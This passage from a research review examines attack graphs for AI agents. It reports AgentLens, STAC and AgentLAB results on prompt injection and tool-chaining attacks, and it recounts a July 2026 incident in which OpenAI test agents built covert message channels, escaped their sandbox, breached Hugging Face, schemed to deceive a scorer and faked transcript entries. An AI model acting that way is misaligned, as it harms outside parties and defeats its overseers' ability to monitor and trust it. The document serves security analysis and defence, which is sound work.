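Severity is the sum of the scores of the weaknesses on the path. For example, a path with a severity of 12 and a length of 8, both the highest in the graph, scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A path with a severity of 9 and a length of 3 scores 0.525 − 0.1125 ≈ 0.41, so it ranks higher. The score favors shorter paths because an attack with fewer steps is likely to be easier. It isn't a probability, and Lv and colleagues didn't need it in their experiments because they tested every remaining path.

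For each path, a language model writes a test input and places it in a realistic task of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the real agent on this task with its defences on and checks for a security violation, such as access to a file outside the permitted folder. Security experts then review the findings.

| Programming agent | Nodes with weaknesses | Paths tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
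| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The process took about 40 minutes per agent, and 12 of the 44 vulnerabilities are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. These results are much stronger evidence than ATAG's case studies, because the testers didn't know the vulnerabilities in advance. There were far more paths than confirmed vulnerabilities, so it is better to treat a path as something to test than as a finding.

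In one of the confirmed cases, Aider could be led to request a web address inside a private network. One function passed the address to another, which fetched it, and neither checked where the address led. Aider asked the user to confirm the request, but that step didn't check the destination. A check in either function would have cut the path.

To estimate how many vulnerabilities AgentLens missed in the five agents, Lv and colleagues tested it on 20 published vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be from about 50% to 90%. AgentLens uses Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data may have included descriptions of these vulnerabilities, but the model by itself found at most two in each of three attempts.

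AgentLens also found more than two existing tools:

| Tool | Langflow | Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz, which tests agents with single prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit, which only reads the code | 0 | 3 |
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |

Lv and colleagues removed the paths but kept the notes on weaknesses, so the language model had to work out the route from the code. This version found fewer vulnerabilities in Aider, as did versions without the weaknesses, the guardrails or the multi-turn tasks. Chance plays some part in these comparisons. When they repeated the last stages five times with the full system, it found seven or eight vulnerabilities each time, with an average of 7.2, so the eight reported in the tables is slightly above the average.

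All five agents in the main test are programming agents. An office assistant has different tools, and its most serious risks may come from the permissions a company gives it, which may not appear in its source code.

### Too many sequences to list

RAS-Eval, the collection Zavrak used to test MCPShield, has 34 tools. An agent with all of them could make 34⁶, or about 1.5 billion, different sequences of six calls, even if we ignore the calls' arguments. With the 2,084 tools in ATBench, an agent could make about 9 billion different sequences of only three calls. Nobody can test all of these, so anyone building an attack graph has to merge similar sequences or leave some out.

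One way to merge them is to group tools by what they could contribute to an attack. If each of the 34 tools reads outside text, reads secrets, sends data out or does none of these, there are only 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six calls. But tools in the same group may differ in important ways. For example, a tool that emails any address and one that emails only approved customers would both be grouped as sending data out.

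Datalog avoids listing sequences of calls. Once the program derives that the agent can obtain the key, that conclusion stays true, so the program doesn't need to check every order in which the agent might have made its other calls. For the same reason, the basic rules can't represent access ending, for instance when an approval expires or the company replaces the key.

Even a small graph can contain many paths. If an attack has ten stages and two possible actions at each, the graph needs only 20 actions but contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. ATAG lists every path, which was practical for three and five agents, and Gandhi and colleagues leave larger systems to future work. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes attack graphs for AI agents that test the security of networks. Its system limits the search by adding detailed goals for a service only after discovering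 that service, so MulVAL mainly derives relevant paths instead of everything an attacker could reach.

### Building the graph from recorded runs

Little published work builds attack graphs from recorded unsafe runs. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest with Agent-BOM, which joins a graph of what the agent has, such as its model, tools and long-term memory, to a graph of what happened in a run. An auditor starts from a suspicious node, traces backwards to its source and forwards to its effects, then checks labels that record, for example, whether the source was trusted and whether the user confirmed the action.

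In the invented run, an auditor could start from the email containing the key, trace it back to the invoice, and find that the user never approved the outside address. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that Agent-BOM reconstructed the attacks in four complex scenarios, including one in which false information stayed in an agent's memory between sessions. Agent-BOM can help explain an attack that has already happened, but it doesn't derive what else the same tools and permissions would allow.

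*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) uses language models to extract attack graphs from the logs of security exercises, but those graphs describe weaknesses in the system under test, not unsafe behaviour by an agent.

An analyst could try to combine parts of different runs. Suppose a poisoned invoice led the agent to open .env in one run, which ended there, and a web page led it to email a harmless file to a stranger in another. Joining the two gives a complete path to the theft that no recorded run followed. The agent might not follow this path, because an agent that emails a harmless file to a stranger may still refuse to email a key. The merged robot graphs had a similar error when they wrongly predicted failures for bowls from the top shelf. To check the combined path, the analyst would have to run the agent on it, as AgentLens does with the paths it derives from code.

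## How well do attack graphs match what agents do?

An attack graph can include paths the agent would never follow and omit paths it does follow. Researchers can identify unrealistic paths by running agents on prepared attacks. Missing paths are harder to find, and some become known only after an incident, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Chains that look harmless until the last call

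*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does harm. In one case, the agent destroys the only copy of an important document after steps that look like ordinary tidying. A language model proposed each chain, ran it in a simulated environment and repaired any calls that didn't work. All 483 test cases therefore use paths that the tools permit. The attacker in these tests is the user, so unlike the invented run, they involve no hidden instructions.

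The attacker had up to three attempts at the harmful call. Across eight models, an average of 80.0% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 91.2% within three. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, two versions of Llama 3 and three Mistral models. Only Magistral-Small had a success rate below 90% within three attempts, at 77.8%, partly because it sometimes couldn't carry out the task. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them.

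The test supplied the earlier calls as a ready-made history, so the agents made only the last call. In an attack graph, the 91.2% therefore belongs on the last edge, not the whole path. If an agent made each of three earlier calls with probability 0.9, it would follow the whole path with probability 0.9³ × 0.912 ≈ 0.66.

The chain also matters less than the headline figure suggests. In a comparison on 390 cases, the full method succeeded in 95.1%, but a direct request for the harmful action succeeded in 72.8%. Some of the difference may come from the full method's extra attempts, since the direct request had only one.

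Attacks succeeded much less often with real file and browser tools than in the simulations. On 32 tasks, GPT-4.1 carried out 35.5% of the attacks with prepared chains and 12.5% without them. The attacker also had to discover which files existed, whereas in the simulations it had a full description of the environment, so it's unclear which change made the attacks harder. An engineer who draws an attack graph usually has the full description, so the graph may overstate what an outsider could do.

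GPT-4.1 both built the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded. Li, He and colleagues leave checks by other models and by people to future work.

They also tested defences that add text to the agent's instructions or change how the user's text appears. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded at once | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
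| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Summarise what the user is trying to achieve overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield: guidelines learned from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits stopped many first attempts, but most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could try again. Unlike AGATE, none of these defences checks where data goes, so the results don't show how well a data-flow rule would work. A secrecy rule wouldn't have saved the document anyway, because destroying it sends nothing outside.

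### The same path with different models

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 644 cases in which the attacker spreads an attack over many turns and adapts it to the agent's responses. The cases cover five kinds of attack, including tool chaining, which follows the same idea as STAC. Another, task injection, is closest to the invented theft, because the attacker hides instructions in several things the agent reads, and the agent carries out the attacker's task alongside the user's.

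The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The defence against tool chaining is the guard model Llama Guard, and the defence against task injection is a small classifier that checks tool results for malicious instructions.

| Model | Tool chaining | With defence | Task injection | With defence | Average of all five attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 48.2% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 81.5% |
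| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 64.7% | 79.9% | 12.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 90.4% | 66.5% | 86.6% | 35.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 48.6% | 21.5% | 2.8% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 49.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.9% |

(The paper prints an average of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five scores average 60.2%.)

A graph built only from tools and permissions would be the same for all six models, although task injection succeeded 93% of the time on one and never on another. An engineer therefore has to measure the probabilities again whenever the company changes the model. Newer models have replaced all six, so the figures are no guide to current agents.

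The success rate also depends on the length of the attack. A single injected message succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.1% of cases, and the longer attack succeeded in 21.5%. An attack graph that used the first figure would underestimate the longer attack's success rate by a factor of about ten.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single messages don't reliably stop long attacks. That is true of tool chaining, where Llama Guard let about half or more of the attacks through. The conclusion seems too pessimistic for task injection, because Llama Guard stopped most of those attacks on every model that was vulnerable to them. It probably helped that task injections contain malicious instructions to detect, while each request in a tool chain looks legitimate.

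### An attack path as a measuring scale

Researchers can also use one fixed attack path to measure an agent's hacking ability. AISI has a simulated network in which the complete attack takes 32 steps, and an agent's score is the number of steps it completes. Unlike a pass or fail result, this score separates an agent that reaches step 20 from one that stops at step 3.

The average number of steps can make a large change in risk look moderate. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability p and stops at its first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

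p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

and the probability of finishing the attack is p³².

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Going from 95% to 98% per step adds eight steps to the average, but it makes a complete attack almost three times as likely.

Real steps aren't equally difficult, so an average could also hide a bottleneck. An average of 16 steps might mean that every attempt stopped at a hard step 17, or that half the attempts failed at the first step and the other half took over the whole network. An agent that takes over the network half the time is far more dangerous than one that always stops partway, so researchers should report how many attempts finished and where the others stopped.

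A fixed path also makes scoring harder when an agent finds another route. If the agent jumps from step 5 to the final goal, the researchers have to decide whether it gets credit for the 26 steps in between. Without that credit, it would score lower than an agent that followed the intended path halfway.

### An attack by a route that nobody had planned

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

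According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, also from August 2026, states that the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

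The agents began leaving messages for each other in an internal store of software packages that they could all access, although nobody had built a channel between them. They also used a previously unknown flaw in the store to get onto the internet, where they found Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the benchmark. METR later found that they seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks and tried to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have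 passed by submitting the answers.

### Reconstructing the attack from the logs

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most of those entries were fragments of files.

Their main methods were text search, classification by language models, and tracing messages between runs:

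| Task | Method | Result or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant runs | Search for the message board's name | 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with an earlier selection |
| Link messages to runs | AI agents searched for the action that wrote each message | Found the exact action for 93 of 100 sampled messages |
| Put actions in order | Estimate times from moments when an agent saw a clock | Median error of 12 seconds where clock readings were frequent, but one error of about nine hours |
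| Find particular behaviours | GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour | Missed some known cases of tampering |
| Sort messages by purpose | Text patterns and a second model | Often confused tampering with transcripts and tricking the scorer |

The investigators built a database of who wrote and who read each important message, which contains much the same information as dependency edges between runs. METR relied heavily on these links to work out how the agents' projects developed. The investigators also grouped one coordinating agent's assignments into six broad categories, most of which concerned making cheating look legitimate. The methods appendix describes no embeddings or attack graphs.

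For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts using keywords related to known steps of the attack. These contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. The later search for the message board's name was simpler, didn't depend on knowing what each agent had done, and brought coverage of the board's activity to a bit over 90%.

### What the investigators could not establish

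Some of the logs were false because the agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, or to replace a command's output. The investigators found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out others that were better hidden.

In the invented run, a faked step 5 might look like a harmless command while the agent sent out the key, so the secrecy rule wouldn't flag it. But the earlier steps that set up the deception left visible traces in the transcripts, so an analyst might catch it by looking for them.

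An early search for deception also missed the faked calls. The investigators found them only after examining its results further and running another search specifically for tampering. Hodoscope is meant to find misbehaviour that such searches miss.

The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves. METR warns that the AI agents doing the analysis made errors, invented differences between datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were examining. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, though it powered only about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected any.

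A large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped or whether they would have reached their goal if they had continued. The record also has gaps, because some messages went through other channels and many transcripts lost small parts when the agents' computing environments reset.

### Would an attack graph have included this route?

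An attack graph contains only the tools, links and goals that its builder listed, or that its rules derive from them. An engineer who relied on the intended design would have linked each agent to the package store but not to the other agents.

The channel didn't have to be missing, though. OpenAI states that when agents first used the store for messages in May, they used credentials it had given them and exploited no vulnerability. A program like MulVAL could have derived the channel from two facts and a rule:

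*Agent A can send messages to agent B if A can write to a place that B can read.*

The engineer would have needed to list the store as such a place, even though its purpose was to supply software. The unknown flaw is a harder problem because no public catalogue listed it. An engineer could assume every service might have an unknown flaw, but the graph would then fill with paths that don't exist.

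The goal would also have been easy to miss. The agents could already pass without attacking Hugging Face, so an engineer who knew how the scoring worked would have seen no reason for them to do it. To include this path, the graph would have needed a goal based on the agents' mistaken belief. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, and a graph in which each agent pursues only its own score would omit this.

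The numbers would probably have been wrong as well. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Suppose tests of single agents had found a 1% chance of joining such an attack. If the agents had decided independently, about five of the 533 would have joined. But these agents ran on the same two models and read each other's messages, so their decisions were closely connected.

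The incident also shows that communicating agents can complete a path together, so analysts shouldn't dismiss a path just because no single run has followed all of it. One agent found working credentials and posted them, and others used them and shared what they discovered.

### Updating a graph from observed runs

An engineer can add a missing link after seeing an agent use it. In this case there was time to do so. OpenAI's timeline shows how often the channel appeared before the attack:

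| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents leave notes for each other in the package store |
| 26 May | An internal team sees agents using the message board around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the store offline after an outage and blocks the routes it has identified |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
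| 8 July | Agents create a new message board in a different part of the store |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. An updated graph might have helped pass this information on, but only if someone had been responsible for maintaining it and had acted on it.

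The update would also have needed to be general enough to cover both the method used in May and the one used in July. The rule about places that one agent can write to and another can read covers both, but a link that recorded only the May method would not have. The probabilities would have needed updating too, because the research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could use the earlier board and may have learned to look for such channels.

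None of these studies or reports measures how much an attack graph improves when engineers update it from observed runs. The nearest evidence is ToolShield, whose guidelines, drawn from earlier attacks, reduced STAC's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 93.4% to 78.1%. But ToolShield changes the agent's instructions rather than a graph, and the earlier attacks took place in the same environments as the test.

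For a direct test, researchers could build one graph from the system's design and another from the design plus runs recorded before a certain date, then count how many later attacks each graph contained. A graph that linked everything to everything would contain every attack but be useless, so they would also have to run agents on the added paths to find out how many were realistic.
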